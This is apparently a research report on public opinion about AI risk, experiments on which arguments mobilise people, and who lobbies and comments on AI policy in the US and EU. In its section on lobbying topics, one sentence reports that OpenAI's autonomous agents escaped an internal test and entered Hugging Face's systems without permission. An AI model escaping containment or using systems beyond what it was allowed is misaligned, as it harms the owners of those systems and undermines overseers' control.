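Open-ended questions are a tougher test of public concern, because people have to think of AI themselves. The British survey asked about extinction, which ought to bring AI to mind, yet respondents named AI only about as often as natural disasters, and far less often than climate change (58%) or nuclear and similar weapons (42%). That survey is two years old, though, and AI has changed a great deal since.

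One reason worry about AI doesn't make it a priority may be that many people see it as a national problem that has not yet reached them. In the Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 63% said it hurts privacy. Asked about their own lives, 43% said AI made no difference, and the rest split almost evenly between saying it hurt and saying it helped.

Views of AI also differ by party. In Pew Research Center's data, 54% of supporters of Democratic candidates call AI very important, placing it ninth among issues. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 34% do, placing it twelfth. In April, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while about six in ten Democrats and independents had an unfavourable one.

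In Britain, too, *UK Compass* reports overwhelming support for more active regulation, based on a 2026 survey of 2,774 adults. RAi UK's June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults found that people were becoming more cautious about AI. Attitudes to AI at work may be more relaxed elsewhere in Europe. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Commission survey in which more than 60% of respondents viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, although 84% wanted them carefully managed.

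### What changed during 2026

Most polls about AI are one-offs, so they cannot show whether opinion is changing. The polling company Gallup, however, has repeated a question about job loss. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. That is a large one-year rise for a question like this. But Gallup asked only workers, and asked about technology in general, so AI is a likely but unproven cause of the increase.

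AI's rank among other issues shows less sign of change. It was eleventh in both Morning Consult's October 2023 survey and Pew's survey three years later. The surveys used different questions and samples, so a modest rise could have gone unnoticed, though a jump into the top five probably would not have.

Opposition to data centres is unusually intense. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, May 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed, assuming that figure is a share of all respondents. Only 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant, according to *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026).

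### Testing which messages move people

Two recent experiments tested whether some arguments would lead people who worry about AI to do something about it. Arguments about extinction did badly in both.

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

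Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 0.2. Respondents have to choose between messages, so they can't rate everything highly, as people often do in surveys. The scores must average zero because every question produces one best and one worst. Some theme therefore has to come last, even if every message would prompt people to contact their representative.

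Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by messages about children, which performed most consistently across different wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored lower, with existential risk last.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, while those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality.

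Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. One mental health message was in the voice of someone who had used AI as a therapist and ended up unsure what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero. Different writers might have produced better messages about extinction.

The experiment shows only that people found messages about extinction less compelling than messages about several other harms. It doesn't show that AI safety as a whole is the least persuasive subject, because AI safety policy also covers weapons of mass destruction.

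Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for extinction's low score. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward counterexample because it affected public opinion. They answer that nuclear war was less abstract, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it relies mostly on the third explanation, since nuclear war is at least as strong a reminder of death.

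### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. The trial tested 11 arguments about AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The organisation reported in Waging Nonviolence that environmental impacts were the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction the weakest.

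On the trial's index of willingness to act, arguments about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are best read as relative because the top one is exactly 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of willingness to act than a promise to sign one.

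If each participant read one argument and the groups were equal in size, about 315 people read each argument. With roughly a quarter signing, two groups of that size could differ by almost seven percentage points by chance. The gap between environmental harm and extinction on the overall index looks too wide to be explained by chance, but small differences between arguments in the middle of the list could easily be due to it.

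Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear or anxiety. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between arguments, because the researchers could assign people arguments but not emotions. People already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund proposal to fund experiments of this kind, Social Change Lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. That fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so a result favouring an environmental message fits its interests. Nothing suggests that this affected the trial, but it is a reason to want another team to repeat the experiment.

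The two experiments agree less than they first appear to. The American one didn't test a message about the environment, which did best in Britain, and the British one didn't test a separate argument about children, which came second in America. Both tested a message about jobs, which came first in America but got a middling score in Britain. Differences between the countries and methods may partly explain this, but the American focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so people may find a message about jobs compelling without seeing it as a reason to write to a politician.

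### From stated willingness to action

Both experiments measured survey responses from people recruited to read about AI. Most people would scroll past such messages in ordinary life. Social Change Lab's proposal listed this as a way the research could fail, since messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anybody outside it.

People can misjudge which messages would motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said they would be motivated by gentle, polite messages. When researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. This is a bigger problem for the American test, which asked respondents to judge the messages, than for the British trial, which compared how people responded after reading different arguments and so didn't rely on their own judgement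 of what persuades them.

Neither experiment can detect the rare person who reads an argument and gives up evenings, or a career, to work on it. If a message about extinction did this to one British adult in 10,000, that would be over 5,000 people, enough to staff many campaign groups, but a trial of 3,467 people would probably include none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved people already in the AI safety community to act, and suggest that such people are unusual. Organised participation may depend more on such people than on the average adult.

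The experiments support only the conclusion that members of the public who have just read a short message are less likely to intend to act if it is about extinction than if it is about most other AI harms. That matters for petitions and mass protests, but much less for whether a foundation funds a few lobbyists.

### What the news covers

Few people have direct experience of severe AI risks, so much of what the public knows about them comes from the news. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o to pick out the negative effects each article reported, then sorted the resulting 47,731 descriptions of harm, drawn from 16,312 articles, into six categories.

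Societal risks were the most common in news coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, then content safety and cognitive risks, then existential risks, and finally environmental ones. The argument that moved British people most in 2026 was therefore about the subject that the news had covered least, so it is doubtful that repetition in the press made it persuasive.

The ranking may have changed, because the sample ends before the data-centre disputes of 2025 and 2026, which have probably pushed environmental harm up the list. The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so major subscription newspapers may be under-represented.

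Extinction gets more attention where people from the technology industry talk at length. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and extracted 1,943 conclusions that speakers had argued for. Existential risk was the subject of 209 of these, employment of 120 and human relationships of 98. Existential risk was also the most polarised topic, with 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. Someone who follows such podcasts could easily overestimate how often other people hear about the subject.

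### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, described a surge of public attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk.

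In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal for safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies.

These events make a useful test because they were about AI safety itself and had little to do with jobs or electricity bills, but the polls around them are poorly suited to measuring their effect. Showing a rise in the October AP-NORC poll would require an earlier reading of the same question. Pew published its ranking on the day of Bengio's appeal, and AI was only eleventh on voters' lists, even if the warnings had already moved it up. By the end of the month, voters' top priorities were the economy,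 healthcare and the Iran war, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

The response to an earlier warning gives some idea of how long such attention lasts. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that interest did not keep growing. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches, which stayed very low overall. If public interest followed the same course in September 2026, it would have faded within weeks. It may have lasted longer because new resignations and appeals kept the story in the news, but coverage can continue long after most readers have lost interest.

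Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the earlier safety events, then rose in late August 2025 alongside searches about AI and suicide. The news at the time was about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. Search data are volatile and cannot show what people wanted regulation to do. Still, people made these searches without a researcher prompting them, and the rise fits the strong results for children in the message test.

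### Is the rise about AI safety?

Fear about jobs shows the clearest measured increase. Data centres draw the most intense opposition, but the reasons people give are mostly local and practical. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll that EIN Presswire cites, 72% of voters who opposed new data centres named electricity costs as their main concern. Concern about children is also high. In the five-country survey, conducted before the Raine case became news, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

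Worry about AI safety proper is widespread, but there is little evidence that it was growing before September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about losing control of AI as steady, at around 60% in polls from 2023 and 2025. This concern probably overlaps with other worries about AI, since a person who wants AI "under human control" may be thinking of a rogue system, a chatbot talking to a child or software that rejects job applications.

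Public opinion therefore gives different organisations different reasons to get involved. A union deciding whether to lobby on AI in 2026 could point to a sharp rise in its members' fears, and an environmental group could point to angry residents in almost any town with a planned data centre. A group working on loss of control over AI had broad public sympathy, but until September it had little evidence that this sympathy was growing.

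## Which organisations lobby on AI, and when did they start?

Lobbying of the American government on AI began to rise sharply in 2023, well before the recent fights over data centres or the rise in workers' fears about their jobs. About 300 organisations reported lobbying on AI in 2022, and more than 1,000 did in 2025. Few of them seem to have lobbied on AI safety, though the way lobbyists report their work makes the number hard to count.

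### What a lobbying report contains

Federal lobbyists report every quarter. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), they must disclose general issue codes, the specific issues and bills, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, the lobbyists' names and the money involved, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The codes cover broad subjects such as taxes, trade and defence. Lobbyists who work on AI choose one of these codes and mention AI in a free-text box, so counting AI lobbying requires searching that text.

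A lobbying report gives one spending total for the quarter, with no breakdown by issue. If a company spends $2 million and mentions AI once among forty subjects, outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on AI. Lobbyists also don't have to disclose whether they support or oppose a bill.

An organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a client. According to Inside Political Law (2025), these thresholds rose from $14,000 and $3,000 in January 2025, so that year's growth in filings cannot be due to lower thresholds.

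Registration also requires at least one person who meets the 20% threshold for time spent lobbying and contacts officials more than once. The House guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One contacts officials but spends 15% of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25% but never contacts an official. Neither is legally a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.

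US lobbying registration rules miss small campaign groups more often than large companies. A charity that pays someone $80,000 a year to spend half her time lobbying Congress about AI risk spends about $10,000 a quarter on her lobbying, and it doesn't have to register if it does little other lobbying. Volunteers never count as lobbyists under these rules, even if they meet many senators.

Registered organisations can also leave some activities out of their spending reports. Testimony and written comments are exempt, as they were in 1996. The standard accounting method also excludes state lobbying and advertisements that urge people to contact their representatives. Companies and trade associations may instead use the tax code's definitions, which include state lobbying and grassroots campaigns. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, uses the tax code's definitions, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the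 standard method, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's reported spending may therefore include work that the other two would leave out.

Congress's audit office, the GAO, checked 101 lobbying reports for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94% of reports and all the issue codes in 87%. The audit doesn't look for organisations that should have registered but didn't.

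### The jump in 2023

The fullest count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI regulation. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "large language model". About 90% of the lobbyists they found in 2025 mentioned AI by name.

| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists | Organisations represented |
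|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 |

The number of lobbyists was flat until 2022 and then rose by 168% in three years. The number of organisations nearly doubled in 2023, rising by 290, and then grew more slowly, by 227 in 2024 and 203 in 2025. This would fit a sudden shock in 2023 or the later stages of an attention cascade, but not a cascade that was still accelerating.

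Many of these lobbyists were probably in Washington already. Between 2022 and 2025 the number reporting AI work rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so the number who didn't mention AI must have fallen by about 1,200. Some of them will have retired and been replaced by new people, but others added AI to their reports. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobbying group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that if you have a background in technology policy, "you've probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist" (*AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025).

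Some companies have done much the same. Lockheed Martin has listed AI alongside hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 in its lobbying on defence spending, according to *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, Truthout's republication of an analysis by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. A contractor of that size would have lobbied on the defence budget even without an interest in AI.

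Software companies were the largest industry group in 2025, with 200 clients and 1,448 lobbyists, or 30% of the total according to Tanglis and O'Grady. That percentage is correct only if each lobbyist is counted once per client and the total includes only corporate clients, because 1,448 is 41% of the 3,570 individual lobbyists. The software group excludes Google and Meta, which the industry classification places under media.

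By the same measure, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of AI lobbying, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, at 91, followed by Microsoft with 63. Large companies each hire many lobbyists, so companies and trade groups probably make up less than 82% of the organisations involved.

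### Why the totals differ

OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations in 2025, about a quarter fewer than Public Citizen, and found that the number tripled in 2023. The growth rate Truthout gives implies that OpenSecrets found about 150 organisations in 2020, less than half of Public Citizen's 315. The difference in growth is probably due to what each search included. Companies were lobbying on self-driving cars before ChatGPT, so a count that includes autonomous vehicles starts higher and then grows more slowly.

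A third count suggests growth had paused by early 2025. The Financial Times found more than 500 organisations lobbying on AI in the first half of that year, about the same as in the first half of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Both this count and Public Citizen's 25% rise for the full year could be right if most of the new organisations began lobbying after June.

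Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025 and almost $420 million since 2019. Nearly $300 million of that total came after the start of 2023, so firms earned more from this work in 2025 than from 2019 to 2022 combined.

This method overstates AI lobbying because it includes the whole fee from any report that mentions AI, even if the lobbyist spent most of the quarter on taxes, and because its search terms include "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses". It also misses some AI lobbying because it leaves out everything that companies spend on their own lobbying staff. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each paid outside firms only about a third of their total lobbying expenses.

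Adding companies' own totals to Bloomberg Government's figure would not solve this. An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include its payments to outside firms in the expenses it reports, so the sum would count those payments twice.

*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million in AI-related lobbying fees for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. More than 100 clients had hired lobbyists for the first time. The $53 million is not comparable with the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government gave for the last quarter of 2025, because the two analyses must have used different counting methods. A 36% annual rise implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million reported as a record at the end of that year. Only the growth rates within each analysis are therefore safe to use.

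### Who moved first

The flat years ended just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its effect can't be separated from that of government activity in the yearly totals. The Biden administration published its "AI Bill of Rights", a set of consumer protection principles, in the same quarter, and congressional hearings followed in 2023.

Legis1, a commercial site that tracks lobbying, dates Anthropic's first federal lobbying to March 2023, two months before Sam Altman asked senators to regulate AI. OpenAI also began lobbying that year, and spent $380,000. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen opposes AI regulation, registered to lobby for the first time between July and September. By then Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues were mentioning AI in their lobbying filings.

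At least one safety group became a lobbying client in the same period. The American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity, did so on 12 September 2023, according to U.S. Senate records.

Altman's hearing in May can't have prompted Anthropic to start lobbying, unless the company knew or guessed that something like it was coming, but it could have prompted any of the organisations that started later. The demand effect that Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) studied in *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* may therefore explain part of the jump, but so may the release of ChatGPT. The federal government had also acted on AI in 2019, when President Trump expanded research funding, and the number of AI lobbyists then stayed flat for three years. However, research funding doesn't threaten anyone's business, so this is weak evidence of how organisations react to the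 prospect of regulation.

Anthropic used outside lobbying firms for about a year before it first reported in-house lobbying, in early 2024. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that hired firms react faster than in-house lobbyists.

The number of AI lobbyists rose by more than 60% between 2023 and 2025, yet AI ranked no higher among voters' issues in October 2026 than it had three years earlier. Concern about AI may have influenced some organisations, but changes in its importance to voters explain the overall growth poorly.

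Lobbyists mostly credit the government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Oprysko that companies used to lobby on AI "in the abstract" and now face real proposals and executive actions. Joel Richard of Invariant, another firm, said that changing public attitudes were becoming a bigger part of the policy conversation. Both men sell lobbying services, so they gain if companies believe that not lobbying is risky, but they also hear clients' reasons directly.

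### The newest figures

Lobbying spending by Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known frontier developers, has grown every quarter in 2026. In the figures below, Anthropic's 2024 spending comes from LegiList, a database of lobbying filings, and OpenAI's is estimated from its reported growth rate. The 2025 figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Quartz (2026) and Infobae.

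| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.72 million | about $1.8 million |
| 2025 | $3.1 million | nearly $3 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1.0 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| July–September 2026 | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the latest quarter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' combined spending at $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Larger companies still spend more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of the 307 lobbyists working for six leading AI and technology companies in early 2026.

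The latest quarter includes Jacob Coxon's resignation and September's public warnings, but it is a poor test of their effect because most of the quarter had passed by then and both companies were already spending more each quarter. The reports for October to December, due in January 2027, should be more informative. New registrations by organisations that had never lobbied on AI would be better evidence of an effect than another quarter of record spending by Anthropic.

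### What they say they lobby on

Many of the newcomers want to sell something. In early 2026, Coretsu, a startup offering AI tools to the government, paid $610,000 to five lobbying firms. Only Microsoft spent more on outside AI lobbying, according to Oprysko. Searching lobbying reports for AI doesn't distinguish Coretsu from a group trying to prevent human extinction, so the text of individual reports is a better guide to what an organisation wants.

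Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers seven issue codes, including defence, energy, health and labour, and the longest list under a single code has 25 entries. The report lists export controls, military AI, jobs, children's online safety, energy for data centres and "supply chain risk", the subject of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The entries closest to AI safety are general ones, such as AI oversight and "legislation, regulations and standards". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) described the company as lobbying on "AI safety standards", but the report does not use that phrase or mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. Anthropic's lobbyists may well discuss these subjects under the general headings, in which case a keyword search of the report would miss it.

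Trade associations often have a narrower interest. The Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.5 million on all its lobbying in the third quarter of 2023. The AI entry in its filing, as quoted by Axios, was about policies affecting "the use of [AI] for creative works", which is a copyright dispute. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired lobbyists to press the White House on data centres. It spent $125,000 in the second quarter of 2025 and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets.

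A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey H. Starr signed for a registrant in Dover, Delaware, covers the same quarter as Anthropic's but sets out a quite different agenda, focused on safety. It refers to "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". The registrant's seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress, worked on funding for research into keeping AI systems under control and on a permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing centre. The report also lists three bills that Anthropic's does not, on risk evaluation, whistleblowers and the reporting of AI incidents.

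Even so, both reports include the annual defence bill, three bills on chip exports or security, and a bill on measuring AI's effect on jobs. Neither report has to state a position, so the two sets of lobbyists could have been working together or against each other on any of these bills.

Named safety groups can also look less focused than they are. The American Security Fund listed the Kids Online Safety Act among its bills. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, on an early AI safety group, lists a 2023 bill on labelling AI-generated content. The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026) described its subject only as issues related to artificial intelligence. A search for "catastrophic" or "superintelligence" would miss these groups, while a search for "safety" would bring in companies that lobby on children's use of social media.

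Developers' lobbying reports can include safety issues too. OpenAI's latest filing, for July to September 2026, shows that it lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Infobae reports that in July, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without permission. The incident gave officials an obvious reason to raise cybersecurity, but the topic was already in the two companies' filings for the previous quarter, according to Quartz, so the incident probably added to existing work.

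None of the published counts separates AI safety lobbying from other AI lobbying. To make a fair estimate, someone would have to read the reports and decide which bills qualify, and headings such as "AI oversight" would remain ambiguous. The estimate would still miss groups below the spending threshold.

### The European Union's register

Small campaign groups are easier to find in the European Union's Transparency Register than in American lobbying reports. Under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, the register covers grassroots campaigns, position papers and contributions to consultations and hearings, as well as meetings with officials. It has no minimum spending level. Groups that don't represent commercial interests must give their budget and main sources of funding, which American reports do not require.

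Lobbyists need to register only for certain kinds of access, such as meeting an EU commissioner. Companies report their annual lobbying costs in broad bands, without dividing them by subject. They also list the EU laws and policies they are trying to influence, so a reader can look for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But a company that registered years ago and later began lobbying on AI may not report this until its annual update, whereas an American company would normally have to report it within months.

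## Who answers government consultations on AI, and who is invited to testify?

Anyone can comment in American consultations, so they should include some of the small groups that lobbying reports miss. But the number of people who comment varies greatly, even between two requests that the same office handled in the same spring.

### Ten thousand responses, then 333

From 6 February to 15 March 2025, the White House invited views on its AI Action Plan, which would set out the new administration's priorities for AI. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, published 10,068 responses under the title *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. It published 333 responses to a later consultation, held from 29 April to 29 May, on how to rewrite the government's strategy for AI research.

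Timing explains very little of this. The White House (2025) described the first period as seven weeks, but the dates make it just over five, only a week longer than the second. Responses to the Action Plan arrived at about 270 a day, and responses to the research strategy at about 11. Canada's government also allowed only 30 days for its AI strategy consultation in October 2025, and received more than 11,300 submissions, according to Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?*

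Some people may have felt no need to write twice, because the government promised to consider the Action Plan responses again when it drew up the research strategy. A university that had already asked for more research funding, for example, did not have to ask again.

The reuse of old responses could explain why many organisations didn't respond again, but most of the missing responses were from individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that about 755 of the Action Plan responses came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organised groups. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom raised copyright. Even if individuals sent all 333 of the later responses, the drop in individual responses would account for 92% of the fall. The main puzzle is therefore why so many individuals responded the first time, which the reuse of old responses can't explain.

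Copyright probably explains the difference in responses. According to CBS News, OpenAI and Google had argued in their own submissions that developers should be able to train AI on copyrighted material, which gave artists an obvious reason to reply. Artists had much less to object to in a research strategy. The US Copyright Office received a similar number of comments when it asked about AI in 2023, with over 9,700 in the first round alone, according to PBS.

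Celebrity publicity may have prompted some submissions near the end of the consultation. Tech Brew (2025) reported that more than 400 people from Hollywood and the music business signed an open letter on copyright, and that publishers' and authors' groups made the same case. But the letter responded to submissions that OpenAI and Google made that March, so it can't have prompted anyone to write in February.

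Somewhat more organisations appear in these records than the number of responses suggests. One Action Plan comment, which RIAA (2025) published, came from ten bodies, including unions for musicians, actors and stage crews and the record companies' association. Some of the same organisations also respond to later consultations. When the White House asked in autumn 2025 which federal rules were holding AI back, the Authors Guild (2025) replied that copyright was not a barrier.

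### Where mass comments come from

Thousands of similar comments usually mean that an organisation asked people to send them. For *Public Pressure*, Devin Judge-Lord collected millions of comments on draft federal rules from 2005 to 2020 and matched them to campaigns by comparing their wording, using methods like those that detect plagiarism. He wanted to test whether rich organisations use these campaigns to buy the appearance of public support, or whether groups with less money use them to bring in the public because they would lose if only insiders took part.

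The evidence fit the second explanation much better. Public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Fake grassroots campaigns were rare and nearly always opposed a large public interest campaign. But running a campaign takes staff and a mailing list, so large groups dominated, and 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of all the comments. Judge-Lord compares these comments to signatures on a petition that accompany an organisation's own detailed lobbying.

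As a result, a handful of issues receive nearly all the comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 25 million of them concerned one decision, the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules. The Action Plan received far fewer responses, 10,068.

At least one template letter circulated during the Action Plan consultation. In *Comment on Request for Information*, written on the last day, Szymczak (2025) described himself as "an everyday American" with a small visual design business and asked for artists' consent, a market for licences and disclosure of training data. His wording closely matches a letter from an animation artist, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces as an example of a near-duplicate. Neither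 letter names an organiser.

It is also unclear how many of the 9,000 individuals used a template. NITRD removed duplicates before it published the responses, so any exact copies would be missing from the published set. Judge-Lord's findings make an organised campaign likely, but artists could have produced similar responses by passing a letter around their networks, each prompted by friends who had already sent one.

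Campaigns of this kind are some of the best evidence that organisations can raise public attention as well as respond to it. According to Judge-Lord, most agency decisions get so little notice that a campaign can multiply public attention many times over. Organisers often also hope to build support for later campaigns. But a comment is only a rough sign of attention, because someone who takes two minutes to send a prepared letter may never think about the issue again.

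### What the respondents wanted

Almost none of this activity was about AI safety as defined here. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used Google's Gemini model to sort all 10,068 Action Plan responses. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague and divided the rest into 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from civil society.

"Civil society" is a misleading name for the last group, which includes individuals, governments, every trade association and companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo. Comparing these figures with IAPP's suggests that individuals made up about 95% of the group. It outnumbered technology companies by 35 to one, but it consisted mostly of artists and other members of the public rather than campaign groups.

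Carvão and colleagues also had the model assign each response up to two of six outlooks, and they read 45 submissions closely themselves. Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership, light regulation and preemption of state laws. Advocacy groups asked for bias audits, legal redress and public oversight. The "safety advocate" outlook, which covered concern about catastrophic and long-term risks, was largely absent among companies, with Anthropic the main exception. Anthropic argued that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them.

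The labels are too imprecise for an exact count of safety advocates. In trials, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on a response's outlook about 85% of the time, and they could both be wrong even when they agreed. In their own reading, the researchers classed Intel as a safety advocate because it recommended secure hardware, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic's submission fits both the safety and national security labels.

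Some of the angriest comments also show how easily such labels could mislead. In 463 responses, the model found no valid second outlook. Most of these treated generative AI as theft, and some called for a halt to further development. A halt is about the strictest AI policy possible, but the respondents who called for one wanted it because of copyright and jobs.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide by counting words and topics in the same letters. Individuals wrote about AI's effects on people's lives, while companies, academics and others focused more on how to develop it. The finished plan resembled the private sector's comments more than the public's, but this does not prove that the comments influenced it.

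### The comments that researchers leave out

Studies of consultations often exclude most of the people who answered. Tran and colleagues studied what evidence each kind of respondent gives to regulators. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, for eight terms such as "frontier model" and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments on a proposal or request. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments in total.

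The researchers then removed 10,452 comments, 76% of the total, because they were shorter than two pages. Individuals had sent at least 8,327 of these, or 80%, and the researchers did not know who had sent the other 2,125. They also dropped unreadable files, supplementary attachments and duplicates, which left 2,664 comments.

Most of the short comments were probably responses to the Action Plan consultation. If the collection includes all 10,068 Action Plan responses, the other 39 dockets had only 3,630 comments between them, or about 93 each, so at least 6,800 of the short comments must have been about the Action Plan. That one docket would then account for 73% of all the comments, a far larger share than the 17% of activity that the largest issue attracted in Baumgartner and Leech's sample of Washington lobbying in 1996.

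Removing short comments changes which group appears largest. Individuals submitted more than half of all 13,698 comments, but businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 that remained, with 709. The filter is still reasonable in a study of evidence, since a two-paragraph letter rarely cites any.

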